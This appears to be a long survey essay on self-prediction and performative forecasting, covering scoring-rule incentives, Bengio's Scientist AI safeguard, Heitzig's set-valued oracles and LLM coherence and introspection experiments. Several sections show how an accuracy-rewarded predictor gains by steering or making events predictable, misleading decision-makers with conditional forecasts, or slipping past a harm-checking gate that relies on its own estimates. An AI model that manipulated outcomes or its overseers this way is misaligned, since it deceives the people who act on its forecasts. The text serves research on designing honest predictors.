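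Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not change a predictor's incentives. She agrees to a price for a ticket that pays out if she answers "yes", before she learns whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no new reason to answer "yes" or "no". He shows that if she judges the agreement by its worst case, she will accept it only at a price that matches her probability of answering "yes". He admits that hardly anyone is that uncertain, but he thinks the probabilities can be useful, for example in helping her identify options that deserve little thought.

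James Joyce, who also gave the accuracy argument for coherence, rejects the ban in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). He thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are special because they can be self-fulfilling. As the forecaster comes to see "no" as the better answer, she grows more confident that she will decide on it. That confidence helps bring the decision about, so her belief is evidence for its own truth. In later work, he adds that while she is still deciding, she may ignore any other evidence about what she is likely to do. If her records show that she usually says "yes", the editor should consider this, but she doesn't have to.

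Liu and Price argue that Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, whereas Ramsey and Levi keep intention and belief separate. Both sides agree that a person doesn't decide what to do by looking at evidence about what she will do. Liu and Price note that a phone assistant could predict its owner's present choice from past behaviour, even if the owner had no probability for that choice.

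Spohn and Levi have shown only that bets can't reveal these probabilities in the usual way, though they claimed more. Any other payment for accurate self-prediction has the same problem.

### Why a scored predictor gains by being predictable

Joyce says that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always a fallacy. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers Bob, who enjoys defying predictions. If someone predicts that Bob will do something, he has a reason not to do it, so what he is likely to do can sensibly affect what he chooses. A scoring rule can have the opposite effect. If the editor pays the forecaster for accurate self-predictions, and the forecaster has predicted that she will say "yes", she has a reason to say it.

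Let x be her stated self-prediction and q the actual chance that she will say "yes". By the formula for the Brier score, her expected penalty is

(x − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can remove the first term by knowing herself well. The second term is 0.25 when q is 0.5, 0.16 when q is 0.8, and zero only when q is 0 or 1, so she can remove it too by always giving the same answer.

This may be harmless. If the forecaster's credence is 0.6 and she samples her answer, her expected self-prediction penalty is 0.24 and she has a 52% chance of being right about the bill. Always saying "yes" would remove the penalty and raise that chance to 60%.

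But predictability is costly when her answer should depend on news. Return to the Monday before the headcount, when she planned to say "yes" after a good count and "no" after a bad one. Suppose that the editor adds her chance of a wrong answer to her self-prediction penalty:

| Her policy | Chance of a wrong answer | Self-prediction penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the headcount | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
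| Say "yes" whatever it shows | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

She gets a better total by ignoring the headcount. She should follow it only if the editor weights the self-prediction penalty less than three quarters as heavily as a wrong answer.

The problem remains if she reports a probability instead of a "yes". If she reports 70% after a good count and 20% after a bad one, her expected Brier penalty for the bill is 0.20. Predicting whether she will report 70% adds 0.16, for a total of 0.36. If she always reports 60%, the total is only 0.24. Each score is proper when the forecaster can't affect the outcome being predicted, but here she lowers the sum by ignoring the count. Training a language model to lower the total penalty could likewise lead it to ignore information, without any deliberate choice by the model.

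A developer could ask a model the same question many times and penalise only the gap between its self-prediction and the share of "yes" answers. A model that samples its answers could then get a perfect score by correctly predicting its chance of answering "yes". This would still somewhat favour fixed answers, because they are easier to predict. The developer could reduce this effect by using the score to adjust only the model's self-predictions, not its answers.

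### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Bengio and colleagues want to keep such incentives out of a predictor altogether. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely claims are without choosing its estimates for their effects. The source texts are first converted into records of who asserted what. A neural network then learns to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from those records. The network can answer directly or average over intermediate claims, such as the steps of a possible proof, that another component suggests. Finally, separate code decides whether to release the answer.

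The predictor has no stake in that decision, but it still has to forecast the effects of its answers. Before releasing an answer, the code queries the predictor for how much the answer would increase the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is above a set limit, the code withholds the answer.

This comparison has to treat the release as an intervention. Suppose warnings about a bank usually appear when the bank is already in trouble. Conditioning on a warning would make the bank's collapse look likely even if warnings had no effect, so the code might suppress a harmless warning. The code needs to estimate how much releasing the warning would add to the risk, given the bank's current state.

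A released prediction is also not new evidence for the claim it is about. If the system publishes "70%" and later treats its own forecast as an independent expert's, it could become more confident for no reason, like the program that imitated the insider. Bengio and colleagues guard against this feedback by training on a fixed dataset, with an objective that doesn't depend on what happens after release.

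The safeguard relies on the same predictor whose answers it checks, so it could fail if the predictor underestimated harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would need to make coordinated errors across many questions, and that their training method would rarely produce one. Their proof depends on assumptions about how training works and doesn't cover unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse. Someone could also use the predictor as part of a system that pursues goals.

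### Acting by predicting oneself

Some AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that language models already act by predicting themselves. If software connects a model to other programs, the text the model predicts can include commands that the software carries out, so the prediction "I will run the test" can come true because the model made it. This view defines actions and goals without referring to reward. An action is something that becomes more likely when the predictor believes it will happen. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions.

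The idea is close to Joyce's account of self-fulfilling beliefs, but the definitions need more work. If you reliably drink whenever you believe you will soon be hydrated, being hydrated counts as an action, although it is a result of drinking. The definition of a goal also leaves out goals that people pursue without expecting to achieve them, such as a young athlete's goal of winning an Olympic medal.

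Prediction may not fully explain a model's behaviour either. Bengio and colleagues point out that training on human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. A model might therefore produce a sentence because similar sentences earned approval, rather than because it was the most likely continuation of the text.

The two views differ over how a prediction leads to effects. In Scientist AI, separate code decides whether a prediction leaves the system. In a language model that acts by predicting itself, the prediction is the first step of the action. If such a model runs a test exactly when it predicts that it will, it would be right whether it predicted running the test or not running it, so accuracy alone can't determine which it should predict.

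## What should a predictor report when its answer changes the event?

A forecast can help bring about an event even if nobody treats it as a command. Suppose that on Tuesday, shortly before parliament votes on the bill, the editor will print the forecaster's probability that it will pass. Some wavering members want to be on the winning side, so a high probability will attract votes for the bill. The forecaster can't just work out her credence and then report it, because her credence depends on what she reports.

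Her reaction function f gives the probability that the bill will pass once she has announced a report x. It treats the report as an intervention, so it includes the votes that the number attracts but not what the number reveals about her evidence. Her report will still be correct after publication if

f(x) = x

A report with this property is a fixed point.

Suppose f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x. If she reports 20%, the probability becomes 28%. If she foresees this and reports 28% instead, the probability becomes 31.2%. Each correction is 0.4 times the size of the one before, so her reports converge on the solution of x = 0.2 + 0.4x, which is 1/3. If she reports 1/3, the probability will also be 1/3.

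Suppose instead that a high reported probability makes the bill's supporters complacent, so that f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x. A report of 80% lowers the probability to 32%, a report of 32% raises it to 60.8%, and a report of 60.8% lowers it to about 43.5%. The corrections alternate between up and down but get smaller, and the reports converge on 50%.

Coherence doesn't require her to report a fixed point. In the first example, if she is certain that she will announce 20%, her credence in the bill should be 0.28. Her credences can then be coherent even though she publishes a number she knows is wrong.

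### When does a correct report exist?

Social scientists argued for decades about whether public predictions of social events could be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, proved that a public prediction can be correct even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a market in which suppliers' expectations depend on a published price forecast, while Simon considered the effect of polls on elections. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both proofs rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A correct prediction exists whenever the quantities are bounded and the reaction is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

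For a single probability, the intermediate value theorem is enough to prove that a fixed point exists if f is continuous. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1. The gap must therefore equal 0 at some report x between 0 and 1, inclusive, and that report is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem extends the result to forecasts with several possible outcomes.

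The argument fails if f can jump. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing if a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 cases. Distancing keeps cases low, and without it there are many. So f is 1 for reports up to 0.5 and 0 above that, and no report is correct, as with the diagonal questions about the forecaster's own answer. If the officials' chance of acting instead rose steadily from 0 at a forecast of 40% to 1 at 60%, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

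One objection to Simon's proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't vary continuously. This is less of a problem for the forecaster, because the probability that a bill will pass can take any value even though the bill either passes or fails.

Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. If the members paid her less attention and f became 0.2 + 0.2x, the correct report would be 25% instead of 33%. In some more complex settings, a correct prediction may not exist. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

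### Why rewarding accuracy can produce a wrong report

Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty when the forecast affects the outcome. To see why, we can put f(x) in place of the forecaster's credence in the earlier formula for the expected Brier penalty:

(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x))

The first term is the report's inaccuracy and the second is the event's unpredictability. As with her self-predictions, she can influence both. With f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x, the whole expression simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2x², which is lowest when x is 0.

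| Report | Probability of passing after the report | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.600 | 0.440 | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |

She gets the best expected score by reporting a 0% chance that the bill will pass, although she knows that its chance will then be 20%. Her pessimistic report makes the bill more likely to fail, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

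With the complacent supporters, the fixed point of 0.5 gets the best score, but only by coincidence. Near a fixed point x, a small change in the report has almost no effect on the inaccuracy term, while the unpredictability term changes at a rate of (1 − 2x) times the slope of f. She can therefore gain by moving away from any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, unless f is flat there or the fixed point is exactly 0.5.

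Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For any number strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function whose only fixed point is that number but for which some other report gets a better expected score. They also show that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

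They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring report is wrong by at most half the steepest slope of f. With a slope of 0.4, that limit is 20 percentage points, which is the error in the table.

For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on how steep f can be. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Audits may help. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes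 audits.

The editor could instead penalise only the inaccuracy term. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate it when the same forecast applies to several similar cases. Say the forecaster reports 30% for each of ten similar bills and four of them pass. The squared gap between 0.3 and 0.4 is 0.01, but some of that gap may be luck, so they subtract 0.4 × 0.6/9, or about 0.027. The result for this batch is negative, but the average over many batches equals the true squared error. If the editor uses this score, the forecaster's best report in the table is 1/3. He can't score a single bill this way, because the estimate needs at least two outcomes.

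A developer can also train a predictor without giving it credit for changing the event. At each step, the predictor reports whatever probability best fits the outcomes its previous report produced, treating those outcomes as fixed. Its reports go from 20% to 28% to 31.2% and so on, approaching 1/3. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a report is stable under such updating exactly when it is a fixed point.

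The same process can happen by accident. The forum post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which people keep asking a predictor the same question while it receives news of its previous answer and their response. Its answer changes each time until it reaches a fixed point.

### Several correct reports

A continuous f has exactly one fixed point if a higher forecast makes the event less likely, but it may have several if a higher forecast makes the event more likely. Palacio-Vera uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" for people who do the same as others, such as depositors in a bank run. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI can correctly forecast a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run.

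*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks a predictor how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the predictor says 10%, 80% or 90%, the chance of success will match its answer. The 80% answer is unstable, though. If people take the forecast to be slightly lower or higher and the predictor keeps correcting itself, its answers will drift towards 10% or 90%.

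Coherence can't determine which number to report. If the predictor is certain that it will say 90%, its credence in success should be 0.9, and likewise 0.1 if it is certain that it will say 10%. If it will toss a fair coin to choose between these answers, its credence before the toss should be 0.5. Each of these positions satisfies the total-probability rule. More evidence about the start-up might change the reaction function, but as long as the function has three fixed points, all three are honest answers.

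A scoring rule may favour one correct report over another for bad reasons. The expected Brier penalty at a fixed point x is x(1 − x), which is 0.16 for 80% and 0.09 for both 10% and 90%. If the highest fixed point were 85%, its penalty would be about 0.13, so among the correct reports the predictor would do best to announce 10% and make the start-up likely to fail. If we penalise only the difference between the report and the probability that results from it, all three reports have a penalty of zero. If the predictor repeatedly corrects its report, the result depends on where it starts, and any starting point below 80% leads to 10%.

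People ask a predictor questions in order to act on the answers, so Heitzig doesn't object to it influencing them. But he worries that a capable system could use its freedom to choose between correct answers to steer events, for example towards a world that is easier to predict.

### What would happen if nobody read the answer?

We can avoid the choice by asking how likely success would be if the predictor's answer were deleted before anyone saw it. The answer can't influence the event in that counterfactual case, so it doesn't need to be a fixed point.

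Heitzig objects that the question assumes the founder won't read the answer, when in fact the founder will. In his detailed version of the example, the start-up has a 40% chance if the predictor says nothing. By his formula, the chance falls to about 31% if the predictor announces 40%, and to about 23% if it announces 31%. A founder who took the 40% as a forecast of what will happen would therefore be misled.

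Defenders can reply that the counterfactual answer is only a baseline for decisions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking first what will happen if people ignore the prediction and take no action, and then what will happen if they take a particular action. The founder could ask how likely success is if she carries on as planned, and how likely if she hires another engineer.

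Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast avoids this problem if its conditions cover every way the forecast could affect the event. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements remain true whatever the officials read, because the forecast affects cases only through their decision about distancing.

This answers Heitzig's objection well when the forecast affects the event only through one person's decision. It helps the founder less, because the forecast also affects her investors' confidence and her staff's effort. To cover all these effects, the predictor would need a separate forecast for each combination of them, and the founder would still not know which combination will occur.

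Conditional forecasts can also reward dishonesty. Suppose a whip can put the bill to a vote this week, when it has a 50% chance, or next month, when it has a 25% chance. He will choose the date with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, he will choose this week, and her expected Brier penalty will be 0.25. If she lowers this week's figure to 20%, he will choose next month, and her expected penalty will be about 0.19. Nobody will find out that the 20% was false, because the vote won't take place this week. (The numbers come from an example in Boeken and colleagues.)

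They prove that no ordinary proper scoring rule prevents such manipulation in general. The whip could instead reward the forecaster if the bill passes, so that she wants him to choose the better date. If he knows that the bill's chances on the different dates differ by at least some minimum amount, he can add a small bonus for accuracy without giving her a reason to mislead him.

### Letting an outside rule choose

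Another proposal accepts that there may be several correct reports but doesn't let the predictor choose between them. In Scientist AI, separate code already decides whether to release an answer. Heitzig says Bengio and colleagues want any choice between self-consistent predictions to follow criteria that people have written down in advance and can audit. One such criterion is to prefer the prediction with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

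In the bank example, this rule would presumably select the 10% forecast, which is correct and makes a run unlikely. The system would still be steering depositors, but its designers would have chosen the direction openly, and others could challenge that choice. The rule gives less guidance about the start-up, whose success might be good for the founder and bad for her competitors. The rule also relies on the same predictor to estimate the harm, so a mistake in that estimate could lead to the wrong choice.

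### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Let C be the set the predictor announces, and f(C) the probability of the event afterwards. C can be empty, meaning the predictor gives no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline probability.

Requiring only that f(C) be in C doesn't settle what the predictor should report. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this condition, so the predictor would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 meets it too, but gives the founder no information. The condition also doesn't account for someone who hears a wide range, settles on part of it and acts on that part.

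He therefore proposes a stricter condition, strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}

The right-hand side contains the probability that results from each way people could narrow C, including ignoring it completely. Strong self-consistency requires that all of these probabilities be in C and that every probability in C result from some way of narrowing it.

Several sets may satisfy this equation, so he selects the smallest. Let F(C) stand for the equation's right-hand side. If we enlarge C, it has more subsets, so F(C) can gain members but can't lose any. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an operation has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged, called its least fixed point.

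To build this set, we start with the empty set. Its only subset is itself, so the first step gives the baseline, a. The next step adds f({a}), the probability that results from announcing a. We keep adding the probability that results from announcing each subset of what we have so far, along with any limits these numbers approach. If f changes continuously with the announced set, this process leads to the smallest answer. f determines every step, so the predictor has no choices to make.

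However, the answer can be awkward. In the detailed version of the start-up example, people find a wide range unsettling, which pulls the outcome back towards the 40% baseline. The smallest set then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the baseline is below the 80% threshold and the process never crosses that threshold. Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" version that must include the baseline and every individual number that would be correct if announced. Here, it gives the range from 10% to 90%.

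### A range for the bill

A simpler variant allows only intervals, so we fill in any gaps at each step. Heitzig proves that the answer is then the interval from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from the baseline, given two assumptions about how people react. First, when a single number is announced, the probability of the event must change continuously with that number and never fall as the number rises. Second, announcing a range must never produce a probability outside those that the individual numbers in the range would produce.

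We can check this with f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x. Suppose the bill has a 25% chance if the forecaster says nothing, and people who hear a range react to its midpoint. Both assumptions then hold. Starting from 0.25, we add f(0.25) = 0.30, then f(0.30) = 0.32, then f(0.32) = 0.328, and so on towards 1/3. She should therefore report "25% to 33%".

If people ignore the report, the probability is 25%. If they settle on any part of the range, the midpoint of that part is between 25% and 33%, so the probability will be between 30% and 33%. All of these results are inside the range. The range also includes 27%, which no reading of the report produces, because we filled in the gap between 25% and 30%.

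With f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x, the first assumption fails because a higher number lowers the probability. A separate theorem covers this case because f is a straight line and people react to the midpoint. If the baseline is 60%, repeated correction gives 60%, 44%, 53.6%, 47.8% and so on. The answer is the smallest interval containing all of these numbers, 44% to 60%. The fixed point of 50% is now inside the interval instead of at one end.

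In both examples, though, the forecaster has only one fixed point, so there was no choice to remove. She could have reported 33% in the first case and been exactly right. If she reports "25% to 33%" instead, people will react to the midpoint of about 29%, and the bill will have a chance of about 32%. She will know this when she announces the range, so she will be telling her readers less than she knows.

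A range is more useful when there are several fixed points, but the designers must still choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision. In the start-up example, the founder hears about the optimistic possibilities only if the designers choose the even-handed set.

The method also needs a good estimate of f for reports that the predictor never makes. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict what would happen after each possible report and scoring it only for accuracy. A separate search would then find the set, and its choice would not affect the network's training. But the network's prediction can be checked only for the report that the predictor announces. If the founder hears "10% to 90%", nobody learns what would have happened after "90%". Heitzig leaves open how to estimate f for the reports that are not announced.

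## Do language models' answers about events and about themselves fit together?

The total-probability rule holds however we divide up the possibilities, so researchers can test language models against it without asking them about themselves. Peter Potash did this with seven models in *Latent Coherence*, published in October 2026. He split each event by a hidden fact that the model had to infer from a short set of records.

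In one set of records, three sources had reported on whether a textile plant would close by the end of the year. One of them, a gazette, had reported that it would stay open. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%, and the prompt gave each source's track record. In five separate calls, Potash asked how likely the plant was to close, how likely the gazette was to be careful, how likely it was to be careless, and how likely the plant was to close in each case. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. The gazette is careful with probability 0.258, and the plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These numbers satisfy the rule, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

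Potash compared each model's direct answer with the answer its other numbers implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For comparison, the forecaster who gave a bill a probability of 0.70 directly and 0.835 by way of her own answer had a gap of 0.77.

All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts:

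| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Wording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

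GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average.

A gap can come from inconsistent judgements or from answers that change with the wording. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, including "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". He counted a gap as noise if it scattered around zero as the wording changed, and as persistent if it stayed away from zero. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap and similar noise, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's scattered around other values. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gaps much more than Gemini's.

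The persistent figures are rough because they come from only 83 cases. Gemini's 95% interval, for example, runs from 0.10 to 0.40. The figures also give extra weight to large gaps, so DeepSeek's is higher than its average gap because it was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few.

The models had little trouble when a simple prompt stated every probability. They did worst when the event required several linked claims to be true and the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words, such as "almost always correct". On those items Haiku's average gap was 0.80, slightly larger than the forecaster's. Reasoning for longer didn't help. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, a model's answers were no more coherent with the wording that led it to reason more.

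He also tested whether models could distinguish an intervention from an observation. One prompt gave the results for 300 batteries and asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, regardless of which production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the rate among batteries that technicians had charged slowly. But the technicians had mostly used slow charging on the line that made longer-lasting batteries, so the correct answer was lower, at 0.605. DeepSeek's other answers implied this correct figure. It had conditioned on slow charging instead of treating it as an intervention, like the program that treated its own random "yes" as the insider's. The models otherwise answered the intervention questions almost perfectly.

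### Guaranteed profits from stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested a wider set of rules in September 2026. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges and their combinations made 14 events, and the models got each question in a fresh session.

In one set of answers, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so someone who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three bets can make a sure profit of about 1.1 cents.

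Andrews and Sarkar divide the largest sure profit by the total amount staked, so that they can compare models on a common scale. They show that this ratio also measures how far a model's answers are from being coherent. If it is 0.01, one could make the whole set of answers coherent by changing each probability by at most one percentage point, and no smaller limit would be enough.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.002, while Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199. Mistral's probabilities would thus need to change by up to about 20 percentage points. Rounding explains almost none of this, since it could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

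They then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a note such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made its answers less coherent. The worst notes raised the sure profit about tenfold. In one, the user said their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%, and in another the user said they felt optimistic. A headline about the company also made the answers much less coherent. The 14 probabilities should stay consistent with each other even when the prompt adds information about the stock, as a headline does and a user's optimism might.

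Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. So the model could produce a consistent set of numbers, but didn't when it saw one question at a time.

### Two probabilities from one model

A researcher also has to decide which number to treat as the model's p. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) calculated Qwen3.8-27B's probability of replying "yes" rather than "no", and also asked it to state the probability. They compared Qwen with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

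Each of their 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not apply, so the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1.

| Source of the probabilities | Average total | Average error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.05 | 0.064 |
| Qwen, probability of replying "yes" | 0.74 | 0.293 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 1.05 | 0.122 |

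Qwen leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs, judging by its probability of replying "yes". Jev's error was about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

A model's chance of giving an answer can also be far from the probability it states. For statements of the form "the label is not X", Qwen's average chance of answering "yes" was about 0.50, but its average stated probability was 0.71. Coherence doesn't require these to be equal, because the model need not sample its answers from its credence. But a researcher who used the chance of "yes" as Qwen's p would conclude that Qwen was underconfident about these statements, while one who used the stated probability would conclude that it was slightly overconfident.

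### Predicting one's own words and conclusions

Self-predictions need a different check, because the correct answer depends on what the model does next. Naphade and colleagues gave models 200 prompts, mostly for creative writing, and asked each model to predict the k-th word of its answer without writing the answer first. They then ran the prompt normally and compared the prediction with the actual word. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was right most often, at 60.4%. GPT-4o scored 55.8%, and the lowest of the ten models scored 38.2%.

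These scores are hard to interpret by themselves. A first word is much easier to guess than a tenth, and the paper gives the range of k as 1 to 10 in its main text but 1 to 3 in an appendix. A model could also do well by knowing how such answers usually begin. Naphade and colleagues therefore also had the models predict each other. Across all their tasks, models without any special training predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

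In the ethical-dilemma test, a model predicts the probabilities it will state after reasoning. The test used 196 dilemmas on which three models acting as judges had disagreed. The baseline was the model's immediate "gut" probabilities, requested without mentioning any later reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its gut answers to the probabilities it stated after reasoning.

The prompt's question was how likely the model was to take each action, and a model can coherently predict that it will choose differently after thinking. If the gut answers were instead credences in a fact, Reflection would require them to match the predictions.

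However, the result may not show self-knowledge. A prompt that mentions careful reasoning could lead a model to consider the dilemma more carefully. Evidence from inside the model fits this explanation. Naphade and colleagues found that the prediction prompt spread Qwen3-32B's attention more widely over the text. Copying that attention pattern into the run that produced the gut answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. That would improve the prediction, but another model could also analyse the dilemma broadly.

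A further experiment shows that a model can learn about its own answers by being trained to give them. Qwen3-8B was trained to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words, but was never asked to predict those words during training. Afterwards, it was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" Training could have linked each question to a word, which would help the model both give the word and predict it without examining its own workings.

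### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

In 2024, Binder and colleagues designed a stricter test of privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer doesn't have. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your output?", and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did, because GPT-4o was the more capable model.

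| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The scores are for types of task that weren't in the training examples. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

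Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behaviour did. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it hadn't just memorised a description of its earlier behaviour.

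The ability was narrow. Before the special training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer to each kind of question. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself. Even after training, the models struggled to predict the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues speculate that a model internally works out the start of its answer and then reads the property from that. This could work for predicting the second letter of an answer, but not for predicting a property of a long story.

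A later objection is that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. In a 2025 experiment, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models, which supports the objection. The comparison covered 21 models, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026).

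By this account, the advantage that Binder and colleagues found could come from similarity, because Llama and GPT-4o are quite different models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a compromise, in which a model may predict itself well because it can use the same learned concepts that produce its behaviour, without explicit awareness of how it works.

Newer attempts have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training helped a lot, but each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. Both models are small, so this doesn't rule out privileged access in larger ones.

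In other experiments, a model estimates its own sampling temperature from a sentence it has just written. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the estimates follow the style of the sentence instead of the temperature setting. When prompted for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally gives a high estimate, whatever the real temperature. Early results looked like introspection because the model named a setting that wasn't in the prompt, but anyone reading the sentence could make the same guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models estimate their own temperature no better than they estimate other models'.

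Song and colleagues proposed a tougher standard. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains, a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. Beating one rival model isn't enough, because another such method might do as well as the self-report. The paper also requires the model to monitor the process behind its answer instead of recalling a stored fact about itself. For example, a model trained to have randomly chosen preferences might describe them accurately. Outsiders can't guess random preferences, but the model may be recalling a fact about itself that it learned during training.

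*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone often can't show that a model is introspecting, so researchers also need evidence that the prediction and the behaviour share an internal cause. That evidence helps explain how a model predicts itself, but the total-probability rule doesn't require it. The rule applies to q however the model arrived at it, and a q learned from records of past answers can be as accurate as one from introspection.

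### Stated probabilities and actual frequencies

Most of these tests ask a model to name one outcome, whereas q is a probability. Binder and colleagues came closer by running prompts 20 times at a temperature of 1 and comparing how often the model gave each answer with how often it predicted that answer over another 20 runs. Training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average difference from 23.0 to 8.7, while training GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. Llama's improvement on less likely answers is surprising, because the training examples had shown only its most likely ones.

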